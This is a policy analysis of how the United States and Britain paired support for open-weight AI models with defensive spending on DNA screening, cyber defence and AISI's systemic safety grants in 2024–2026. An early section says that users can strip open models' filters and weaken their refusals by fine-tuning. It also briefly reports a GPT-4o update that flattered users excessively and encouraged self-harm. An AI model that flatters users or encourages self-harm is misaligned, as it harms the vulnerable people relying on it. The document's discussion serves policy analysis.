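# Government support for open AI models alongside defensive investment, 2024–2025: promises and budgets in the United States and Britain

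## What does it mean to pair support for open models with defensive investment?

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model. In 2024 and 2025 several governments encouraged developers to publish such models, which let small firms and universities build on advanced AI without depending on a few large suppliers. Governments also promised to make AI harder to misuse, mainly by screening orders for custom DNA, strengthening cyber defence and paying for research on how institutions withstand attacks. The United States included both policies in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, set up Systemic Safety Grants for research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure that adopt AI.

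A government that supports both open models and defensive investment in the same period pairs them in a loose sense. Showing that it meant them as one policy, or that it paid for both, requires separate evidence.

### Open weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send in requests, as Anthropic does with Claude. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model as files for anyone to copy.

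Politicians and companies often call such models "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. Most developers publish the weights but keep back the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Meta also attaches restrictive licence terms to its Llama models. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the parameters, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data that the developer may legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. When volunteers checked existing models against the definition, Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed. The distinction matters to researchers who want to study how a model was made, but much less for misuse, because an attacker needs only the weights.

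A company protects a closed model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Publishing the weights removes most of these protections. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who runs the model can switch off any filter that came with it and weaken its refusals by fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples. A small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese developer Z.AI, which itself publishes open weights, wrote that document with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Not every attacker needs the skill to remove the protections, because one competent team can do it and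 post the result for ordinary users to download.

Developers have one more durable safeguard, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can withstand malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. But a user can still give the filtered model the missing documents and ask it to work from them.

Developers can't withdraw an open model the way they can a closed one, as two OpenAI releases show. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind its chatbot. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. Users were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting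 sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

### The reasoning that joins the two halves

If a developer cannot control a model after release, defences are needed at the points an attacker still has to pass. Someone who has used a model to design a dangerous virus still needs to obtain the DNA, and the company that makes DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. Someone who has used one to write an intrusion tool still needs a network with an unrepaired flaw, which the network's owner can repair. These defences work the same way whichever model the attacker used and whatever safeguards its developer added. A government that wants the benefits of open models therefore has a reason to spend on DNA screening and network repairs, and that reason becomes stronger the more freely it allows release.

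*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain in which a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Governments can act on the first two links by restricting the technology, and on the last three through what the paper calls adaptation. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, the firm can make its employees' contact details hard to find, train them to recognise the emails, and plant false documents on its servers so that whatever the thief steals is worth less. The paper argues that without adaptation, the main ways of avoiding unacceptable harm from open release all involve restricting openness.

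Restricting AI models also gets harder with time. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that any given capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is expensive only at first. This gives governments an "adaptation buffer", the time between a leading company first building a capability and everyone having it, and she advises using it to put defences in place.

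People who accept this much still disagree about restriction. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on the technology. Toner would accept modest delays to open release, because they lengthen the buffer. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, grant that limits on access might help briefly but would put the effort into resilience instead. Tse and colleagues make resilience a condition of release, so the same model can be acceptable to publish in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one. On that view, a government that wants open models has to show that its defences are good enough, which is much harder than showing that it has some.

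The obvious objection is that defences take time and may not cover every attack. The time available to build them is short and has been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or that overhauling the security of power and water companies may be too hard.

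The deeper difficulty is coverage, because screening stops only attackers who order from a supplier that screens, and repairs protect only the organisations that make them. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-enabled threats, and they cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. Tools that find software flaws can also help either attackers or defenders, depending on who runs them first.

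This weakens any claim that a few defensive programmes make open release safe. I do not think it defeats the case for building defences, since cheaper AI makes them necessary whether or not governments restrict open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position. It makes societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research because prevention was showing gaps, and keeps the three pillars that concern the AI systems themselves.

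### Telling one policy from two

A government can support open models by giving developers money or computing time, buying open models for its own offices, or promising not to restrict their release. These forms of support differ greatly in cost, and the promise requires no budget. For example, the AI Action Plan, annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer".

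Defensive investment means public money or rules that make an attack harder or less damaging whichever AI model the attacker uses. Examples include research grants, a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and the salaries of officials who warn hospitals about new software flaws. Research on making open models harder to tamper with may be useful, but it does not count because an attacker can pick a different model. Open models are a borderline case. A government may present its support for them as defensive, with some justification, because defenders can run them on their own machines to look for weaknesses, but attackers get the same models on the same day.

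Most defensive programmes also have purposes unrelated to open models. Governments were defending against hackers long before anyone published a large language model, so a cyber-defence budget in the same year as an open-model policy is weak evidence that the government meant to pair them.

A government passes the document test if the same documents contain both support for open models and defensive investment. The test is easy to pass because a national AI strategy can cover almost any topic.

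A text passes the argument test if it gives one half of the pair as a reason for the other. For example, it might say that the government will fund screening because nobody can recall a published model, or that it can accept open release because certain defences are in place. A text that covers the two halves in separate chapters that never refer to each other would fail. The defences it describes would still protect people, but officials would have no stated reason to increase them when open models improve.

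The money test is whether both support for open models and defence receive funds. A government can immediately keep a promise not to restrict open models, but defence needs staff and budgets every year. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says a government needs legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies and early-warning systems to build resilience, and calls the American record so far underwhelming.

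### From promise to spending

The yearly budget process in the United States has three stages: the president's budget, action by Congress, and the execution of the laws that Congress passes (White House, 2026). The president's budget is a request, and Congress provides the money in an appropriation act. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses budgets for Congress, warns against confusing an appropriation act with an authorization act. An authorization act sets up or continues a programme and may name a sum, but for most programmes of this kind it leaves the funding to a later law.

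An agency with an appropriation can make obligations, which are legally binding commitments such as signed contracts. It makes an outlay when it pays the bill. Money that the agency does not commit in time lapses, and Congress can cancel uncommitted money earlier through a rescission. Budget tables do not record the last stage, delivery, such as a screening system that works or a hospital with repaired software.

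An invented example shows how an announced programme can end up without funding. In July the White House publishes a strategy that includes a scheme to protect rural hospitals from hackers. The following February the president requests $40 million for it, for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. Congress has not finished its spending bills by then, so it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically repeats the previous year's funding, which is zero for a new scheme. In January Congress passes the full-year act and leaves the scheme out. Hospitals have received no money from the scheme, although the strategy is still on the White House website and the budget documents still show $40 million.

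Suppose instead that Congress had provided $20 million and the agency had signed grants worth $12 million before the money expired. A newspaper could then accurately report $40 million, $20 million or $12 million for the same scheme, depending on which stage it looked at. Even when all goes well, the new fiscal year begins eight months after the February request. That is longer than closed models' lead over open models in hacking, as measured by AISI. An agency can sometimes move faster by using staff and general funds it already has, so a missing budget line does not prove that it did nothing.

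In Britain the Treasury holds most of the power over a new programme. According to the UK government's *What is a Spending Review?*, departments send their bids to the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, who weighs them against the government's priorities and agrees a budget with each minister before the Chancellor approves the final sums. In 2024 the government promised to set day-to-day budgets for three years at a time and investment budgets for five, with a review every two years. The Institute for Government's *Departmental budgets* explains that these limits can still change between reviews when the Chancellor announces a new policy or the Treasury releases money from its emergency reserve.

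Parliament must then authorise the spending in law. Departments submit their spending plans to the Commons as Estimates, and the Hansard Society notes that the resolution approving them has only political force until an Act follows. The Treasury presented the Estimates for 2026–27 on 29 April 2026 (*Main Supply Estimates 2026 to 2027*, 2026). A government with a majority can normally count on winning these votes, so a British programme is more likely to shrink when the department divides up its budget or hands out the money.

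Governments usually distribute research money through grant calls. The department or institute publishes a total and invites proposals, reviewers choose among them, and officials sign the awards. The published total is often a maximum. The list of awards, with names and amounts, is the closest British equivalent to the American obligation. A funded project may still need a year or more to produce anything a hospital or power company can use.

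## What did Britain's systemic safety grants pay for, and did Britain back open models too?

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's Technology Secretary, announced the grants on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. The grants offered researchers up to £8.5 million to study how to protect society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. AISI had begun by testing AI models, and Donelan said in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* that the next phase had to be about "making AI safe across the whole of society".

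The AI Safety Institute (AISI) expected to make about 20 exploratory awards and then invite bids for more substantial projects, according to its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published on the day of the announcement. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, joined AISI on secondment to lead the scheme with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at the institute.

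Donelan's Conservative government lost the general election that July. Peter Kyle, the new Labour Technology Secretary, kept the scheme and opened it to applicants on 15 October. The first phase was worth £4 million, enough for about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each. The rest of the £8.5 million would follow "in due course", according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. AISI ran the competition with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, which supports businesses. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder.

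Kyle gave an economic reason for the grants. He wanted companies and public services to adopt AI quickly, and thought this depended on public trust. Research on where AI systems fail and how to make them dependable would help earn that trust. This argument concerns the AI tools that British organisations adopt and has little to do with models that attackers might download.

### What AISI meant by "systemic"

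The AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguished systemic safety from model safety, which tries to make models less dangerous by testing them and adding safeguards. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to explain the difference. The grants could fund a project to help people trust legitimate content even while AI tools went on producing unreliable content, but not one to retrain a model to give more accurate answers.

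The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes a similar division of labour for hacking. The institute's model tests measure how much a model could help an attacker. Systemic research would measure how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such attacks and look for ways to reduce that vulnerability, including by giving defenders AI tools.

That essay cites the paper on societal adaptation by Bernardi and colleagues only to support the idea that research can show governments which protective measures to pay for. It does not mention open release, although the argument for linking open release to such defences was in its footnotes.

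Applicants could propose work on almost any part of society. AISI asked them to look two to five years ahead and to assume that AI would spread to more sectors, produce better audio and video, and take actions on users' behalf. Its suggested topics included how insurers price AI risks and how police call handlers use AI assistants. It also suggested work on AI tools that screen DNA orders or spot new pathogens early, and on automated systems that detect and respond to network attacks.

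Most of the suggestions dealt with organisations that come to rely on AI. AISI's longest worked example was a project on legal and medical chatbots. Public bodies did not know how many people relied on the chatbots' advice, had no standard way to judge how much reliance was appropriate, and lacked scenarios for what would happen to the legal and medical systems as use grew. A good proposal would fill one of those gaps.

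### How AISI chose the projects

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave the rules for the grants in *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, its answers to applicants' questions. A project's leader had to work for an organisation in Britain, which could pass up to 30% of the grant to foreign partners. Winners would own whatever they invented, but had to publish their findings and release any software under an open-source licence. AISI wanted governments and others to be able to take up new tools quickly.

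According to the same document, reviewers from outside AISI and UKRI would read every proposal, and an expert panel would then assess a shortlist. AISI warned that it might choose part of the shortlist at random, as some research funders do when many proposals are too close in quality to rank. It wanted projects that were innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable.

More than 300 teams applied. According to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, more than 150 external reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed those proposals on merit and potential impact. The institute made the final choice and funded 20, about one applicant in 15.

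### What the 20 projects studied

Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, won a grant to study how AI-enabled disinformation can worsen unrest during security incidents and how the authorities can reduce the risk of public disorder. This is the clearest case of defensive investment among the 20 grants, because any method they found would work whichever model had produced the content.

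Several projects dealt with accidents. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham proposed a process for investigating and learning from incidents involving AI. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, worked with the firm Emlyn Square on the use of AI in high-hazard industries. The company Newton's Tree worked on the oversight of language models in clinical care. King's College London joined two robotics and maritime firms to study what training people need to work with AI-controlled machines.

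Other teams worked on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford set out to define, test and certify the safety of agents that operate a computer directly. A group at Leeds studied how agents might cooperate when helping run telecom networks. At Imperial College London, Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi worked on ways to run a model while keeping the data people send to it confidential.

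Some of the awards seem to fall outside the scope AISI had set. Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang received a grant for "AI and Hard Choices", which AISI listed under improvements to how AI systems make decisions, a topic closer to model safety than to protecting institutions. Two other projects, at Edinburgh and King's College London, evaluated how AI agents behave when they compete or cooperate.

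None of the 20 titles mentions DNA, pathogens or the defence of networks, although AISI had suggested all of these subjects. A few projects, including the one on disorder, concern people who misuse AI. In another of these, a team from Southampton, University College London and Queensland studied the privacy risk from models that can work out where someone took a photograph. More of the projects protect an organisation from its own AI tools. That work fits AISI's definition of systemic safety, and much of it is probably useful to hospitals and regulators. But only a small part of the scheme defended against misuse, which is the kind of defence an open-model policy needs.

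AISI expected the projects to last 12 months. A grant of £200,000 can pay for perhaps one or two researchers for a year, so the likely products were papers, prototypes and advice. In January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reviewed AISI's achievements. It listed a report on AI trends, ten papers at a leading AI conference and a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, but did not mention the grants or their results.

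### What happened to the remaining £4.5 million

The first phase left £4.5 million of the £8.5 million unspent. AISI had told applicants that early results would guide a second phase. One of its two main measures of success for the first phase was whether projects identified promising directions for larger grants. It gave no date or budget for those grants.

In January 2025, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a national AI strategy that Kyle had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, recommended expanding the scheme. The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published the same day, marked the recommendation "Agree" but promised only that DSIT would "seek to prioritise additional funding" for the scheme at coming Spending Reviews, with a target date of spring 2026. The Treasury had not agreed to provide the money.

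The 2025 Spending Review gave AISI as a whole £240 million, sixty times the value of the first phase of the grants, to expand its work on model testing, foundational safety and societal resilience. DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), gives this figure but does not divide it between the three purposes, so some of the money could still pay for work like the grants. The report also announced an £11 million fund for AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems work as their makers claim. Clifford had recommended support for assurance together with the larger grants programme, but only assurance received a named sum.

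A September 2025 update to the consultancy BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (2024) gives a different account, reporting that the government had confirmed a second phase that July. The AI Security Institute's own grants page contradicts this, or at least does not support it. In September 2025 the page described 20 projects in progress and a closed application window, and listed no further systemic grants to apply for. DSIT's progress report four months later did not mention a second phase either. Without an official announcement, BABL AI's claim is not good evidence, and the £4.5 million belongs among the sums that Britain announced but did not visibly award.

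### A new name and other priorities

Kyle announced AISI's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, after grant applications had closed but before the winners were announced. Ten days later he explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

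Many of the systemic projects did not fit this new remit well. These included projects on AI risk training for union workers, the use of AI by local councils, and AI in judges' decisions. The change of priorities may be why AISI did not launch a second phase, though no official document gives a reason.

AISI started another grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, less than three weeks after the renaming. It offered £5 million in awards of £50,000 to £200,000, and the UK government linked it to the institute's "renewed security focus". Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply. AISI normally pays grant recipients only after it has approved a final report, so a project that produces nothing should cost it little.

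No official document identifies the Challenge Fund as the second phase. The fund's total is close to the missing £4.5 million, and the subjects overlap, since the fund covers the protection of critical systems from failure. But it also paid for research into the safeguards that developers build into models, which the systemic call had excluded.

AISI's largest grant scheme funded a different field, alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers and users intend. AISI launched the scheme, the Alignment Project, with £15 million in July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the White House had called for similar research a week earlier. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, and AISI announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries. The average award was about £450,000, more than twice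 the maximum for a systemic grant.

Not all of the £27 million was British public money, so the figure overstates AISI's own spending on safety research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia also supported the project. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called it "a funding consortium" in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

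The Alignment Project also had trouble with its second round. In February 2026 the government promised to open it that summer, but by August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026. AISI still expected to offer other academic grants, so it might return to funding systemic safety.

Alignment research improves only the AI systems whose developers adopt its results, so although it may matter a great deal, it is not defensive investment. AISI gave its larger and better-advertised awards to alignment research, the kind of safety research that open release weakens most.

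### Open-source code and open-weight models

Clifford's plan recommended that, when deciding how to acquire AI tools, departments support open-source solutions that other organisations could adopt. It also recommended that departments publish their own code where possible, and that a public "AI Knowledge Hub" collect such tools. The government accepted all these recommendations and promised to publish the code of one or two AI tools that public bodies were already testing.

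These recommendations concern software that the government writes or buys. One example is Caddy, an assistant that Citizens Advice built with the government to help call handlers find guidance. In early tests on 1,000 calls, it could halve response times, and staff could use 80% of its answers without changes. The government published Caddy in July 2025 so that call centres elsewhere could use it. Publishing an application like this helps other organisations build services, but it does not release a new AI model. The government's reply to Clifford, which covers all 50 recommendations, does not mention open-weight models.

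Britain's support for open models came six months later, funded by Meta, which gave the Alan Turing Institute $1 million for an Open-Source AI Fellowship. The fellowship places AI experts inside government for 12 months to build tools on models such as Meta's Llama. In *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the UK government said it expected such models to reduce costs, and Kyle linked the fellowship to "sovereign capabilities" in national security and critical infrastructure. TechInformed reported that the first fellows came mainly from universities, including Surrey, York and Manchester.

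Meta (2025) argued that open models would let the government develop its own tools without depending on closed systems from overseas companies. Meta is itself an overseas company with a commercial interest in governments using its models, but its argument has some force. Once officials have copied the weights onto government machines, no foreign supplier can withdraw the model or raise its price, although being unable to recall copies also makes open weights hard to control.

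Britain first offered public support in kind specifically for open-source AI developers in June 2026. After a weekend event with the chip company Nvidia, Narayan offered the strongest teams 160,000 GPU-hours on publicly funded supercomputers, worth more than £500,000, according to the UK government's *New backing for open source AI builders*. That is equivalent to running 100 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for about two months. It is enough to turn a prototype into a working tool, but far too little to train a leading model.

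Britain's sovereign-AI programme is many times larger. The government set aside up to £500 million to invest in and support British AI companies, and launched the fund in April 2026. According to the government, a single start-up can receive up to a million GPU-hours, six times the total shared by all the open-source teams.

The fund aims to grow important AI companies and keep them in Britain, not to promote open models. A company could meet these aims with open or closed models. The fund's first grants for shared assets focus on datasets and automated laboratories, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*. DSIT's progress report of January 2026 describes the fund at length but does not mention open-source AI.

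### Britain's position on restricting open weights

The Labour government came to office promising to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It repeated the promise when it opened the grants in October 2024, and in January 2025 it said it would consult on a law that would also give AISI a statutory basis. Such a law could have affected open release, depending on which companies it covered and what they had to do before releasing a model. The government did not explain how it would treat open weights, and DSIT's progress report a year later mentions neither the law nor a statutory basis for AISI.

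Kyle's letter of February 2025, written a month after DeepSeek published R1, comes closest to a policy on open models. "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from," he wrote, and he instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "open or closed". AISI later measured how quickly open models were catching up with closed ones in hacking, and in 2026 it took part in a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

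Testing an open model can help a hospital or a bank learn what kind of attack to expect, but it is separate from deciding whether people may have the model. In the documents of this period, Britain neither restricted open weights nor promised to leave them unrestricted, so developers could publish what they liked, as before. But this was a policy by default, and ministers did not have to explain what protection should go with it.

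### Cyber defence and DNA screening

Britain's larger defensive programmes were in other parts of government, and most had separate origins. The government published its National Cyber Strategy in December 2021, with £2.6 billion over three years for cyber security and replacing old government computer systems. That was nearly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the strategy cannot have been a response to open language models.

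Later programmes dealt with AI more directly. In November 2024 ministers announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with £8.22 million in initial government funding, to study how AI affects national security. Kyle named the laboratory in his letter as one of AISI's partners, along with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defending their networks. AISI, DSIT and the centre have since started a research programme on secure computing systems for AI. In January 2026 the government published its Government Cyber Action Plan, with more than £210 million to make public services harder to attack.

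The cyber action plan is over fifty times the size of the first phase of the grants. It protects systems that attackers target, so it fits the definition of defensive investment more clearly than most of the 20 research projects do.

Sovereign AI money may add to Britain's defensive spending. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* lists cyber and national security among the problems for start-ups to solve. But the competition pays for products, and its other themes include shorter hospital waiting lists, so only part of the £100 million can count towards defence.

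Britain relied on guidance for DNA screening, which DSIT published in October 2024 for companies that make DNA to order and for their customers. It recommended that suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. Suppliers had no legal duty to follow it, so they could ignore it to avoid the cost of screening. In the same month AISI opened the grants and suggested AI tools for DNA screening as a possible project, but none of the winning projects took up the idea.

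### Did any British document join the two policies?

Clifford's plan narrowly passes the document test. It recommends both larger systemic safety grants and support for open-source tools, but in separate chapters, and the open-source recommendations are about code. Very little in the plan would meet a stricter test that looked for defensive investment alongside support for open-weight models.

Britain funded both defensive work and open models in some form, but it spent far less on open models. AISI committed up to £4 million to the systemic safety projects, and the government spent much more on cyber defence. Support for open models consisted of about £500,000 of computing time and a fellowship that Meta paid for. The government's direct support was so small that it can hardly have created a need for new defences. The models that attackers in Britain could download came overwhelmingly from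 American and Chinese companies, and they would have been available whatever DSIT did.

No British document discussed here passes the argument test. None of the papers on the systemic grants mentions open-weight models, either as a danger the research should address or as something better defences would allow. The papers on the fellowship and the computing time do not mention the grants. The few passages that come close to connecting the two subjects are about something else.

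Grant-holders must publish their software under an open-source licence to spread the results of publicly funded research. This requirement applies to the researchers' own tools. In a separate competition, Sovereign AI asks companies for ways to manage the security risks of AI agents and prefers solutions "built on open-source frameworks". Its stated reason is that open frameworks make wide adoption easier. These frameworks are software for building agents, and a company can use them with a closed model.

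The fellowship comes closest to linking support for open models with defensive investment. Among the tools that fellows might build, the government listed AI systems that work offline, so that emergency crews and hospital staff can keep using them when the power or the network fails. An open model makes this possible because it can run on a machine in the ambulance or the ward. Officials presented this resilience as a benefit of using open models, but did not ask what other people might do with the same models, or what Britain should spend to prepare for it.

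British ministers Donelan, Kyle and Narayan all presented safety work as a way to earn the trust that would let AI spread through the economy. That was a reason to fund research on chatbots in hospitals and AI in dangerous workplaces, which is much of what the grants paid for, but it was no reason to increase the grants when open models became more capable. When AISI reported in July 2026 that open models were catching up faster in hacking, the government's case for the grants did not link that finding to the unspent £4.5 million.

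## What did the US government do about open models and defence in 2024?

The United States had policies to support open models and invest in defence before Donald Trump returned to office. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of AI tasks with deadlines. These included a study of open-weight models, a scheme for screening DNA orders, trials of AI in cyber defence and a pool of computing power for researchers. An executive order can direct how agencies use money that Congress has already provided, but it cannot provide more.

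### Biden's instructions

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took no side on open weights. It refers to "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy). The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy.

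The study was to cover "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do dangerous tasks well, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Biden also told Commerce to make companies developing such models report their safety tests and how they protected the weights from theft.

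Biden had firmer plans for biology. He gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for how DNA suppliers should screen their orders, and the office published it in 2024. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, and the Department of Homeland Security would test how well the screening worked. Biden's stated reason, that AI could substantially increase the misuse of synthetic DNA, applies to closed models as much as to open ones.

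President Biden told regulators to assess every year how AI might make critical infrastructure easier to attack. Homeland Security was to write AI security guidance for the companies that run this infrastructure, and White House officials would then work towards making parts of it compulsory. The Pentagon and Homeland Security each had to run a trial of AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in government systems. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had already started the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that do this kind of repair.

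Both the screening and the repairs count as defensive investment.

### How much danger does open release add?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, carried out the study of open weights. NTIA drew on 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024.

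NTIA measured marginal risk, the danger that open release adds to what already exists. A risk counted only if it was greater than the risk from a similar closed model, from other technology such as a search engine, and from weights that people could already download.

The third comparison is there because nobody can recall a published model, so a restriction works best on future ones. But each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged, so a series of models could each add a little danger while the total grew a great deal. NTIA partly guarded against this by warning that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another.

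NTIA concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than people could find on the internet. Anyone making such a weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA considered the added risk from hacking uncertain and thought phishing and similar deception might be the largest near-term problem.

NTIA had firmer evidence of harm from image models. People were already using open ones to make sexual images of children and fake intimate pictures of real people. But these models were far smaller than the ones Biden had asked about, so a restriction based on his definition would not have covered them.

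NTIA also considered rival states. It judged many American open models to be better than most closed models from other countries, so a rival could use them instead of paying to train its own, which would weaken US controls on exports of advanced chips. But countries that adopted American models would be less likely to adopt a rival's. DeepSeek published R1 six months later, and after that, limiting American releases would have done much less to prevent anyone from getting strong open models.

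### Why NTIA advised against restrictions

NTIA compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict weights for now.

Restrictions would have hampered outside research into how dangerous open models were. Developers and investors might have moved abroad, and other countries could have published equivalent models anyway. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the publication of model weights.

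A legal limit based on model size would also have become outdated. Meta's Llama 3 8B has too few parameters to meet Biden's definition, but NTIA noted that it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

NTIA thought that limits on models trained on biological data might make weapons harder to design, and that such targeted rules could have fewer drawbacks than broad ones. But it concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for later models.

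NTIA acknowledged a problem with waiting for better evidence before restricting open models. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may prove a model is dangerous only after its release, when a restriction can no longer do much. NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning, since open models were likely to match them within months or years.

### The monitoring plan

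Under NTIA's plan, officials would first collect evidence by encouraging or requiring audits of leading closed models and by paying for research. They would also keep a list of specific risks, with a warning sign and a threshold for each. When a warning sign crossed its threshold, they would consider restricting models or taking other protective measures.

They would also track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. Toner's "adaptation buffer" is nearly the same interval, but she wants governments to use it to build defences, while NTIA wanted to know how long officials had to decide whether to restrict models.

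NTIA illustrated the method with a made-up decision table for a model that helps people build a weapon. The table is based on both how much training a person still needs to succeed with the model's help and how hard the materials are to buy.

If the model is enough for someone with a specialised master's degree and the law only requires suppliers to track purchases, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the law instead requires licences for buyers and sellers, the table's advice is to do nothing, so tighter control of materials allows the weights to stay open.

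This stops working once the model is enough for a hobbyist or an average adult. In those cases, if the law already regulates the materials heavily, the only option in the table is to restrict models. If regulation is lighter, officials could restrict the materials instead.

NTIA meant the table only as an example of the reasoning, but it shows how a government could make its tolerance of open models depend on its defences, which no British document had done. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) again named limits on materials as a possible response to biological risk.

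The government was not ready to carry out the plan. NTIA admitted that it lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Monitoring across government would probably need "significant investment", and agencies would have to hire scientists, lawyers and policy analysts. NTIA gave no cost estimate and could only recommend the programme to the president.

Neither Congress nor the administration appears to have ever funded the plan as a programme. Other bodies did some of the same work. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, planned to test leading models before and after release. Britain's AISI later measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones in hacking.

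### Computing power for researchers

Biden's order gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, 90 days to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). An earlier government task force had recommended creating this shared pool of computing power, data and software for people outside the big companies. NSF launched the pilot on 24 January 2024, just before the deadline.

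Ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations joined at the start, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. Six national supercomputers took part, including Frontera and Lonestar6 at the University of Texas's computing centre (TACC, 2024). Researchers and teachers in the United States could apply to use the resources.

The pilot was to last two years. NSF presented it as a proof of concept that would attract enough investment for a full version, according to AFCEA's *NSF Launches Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot*.

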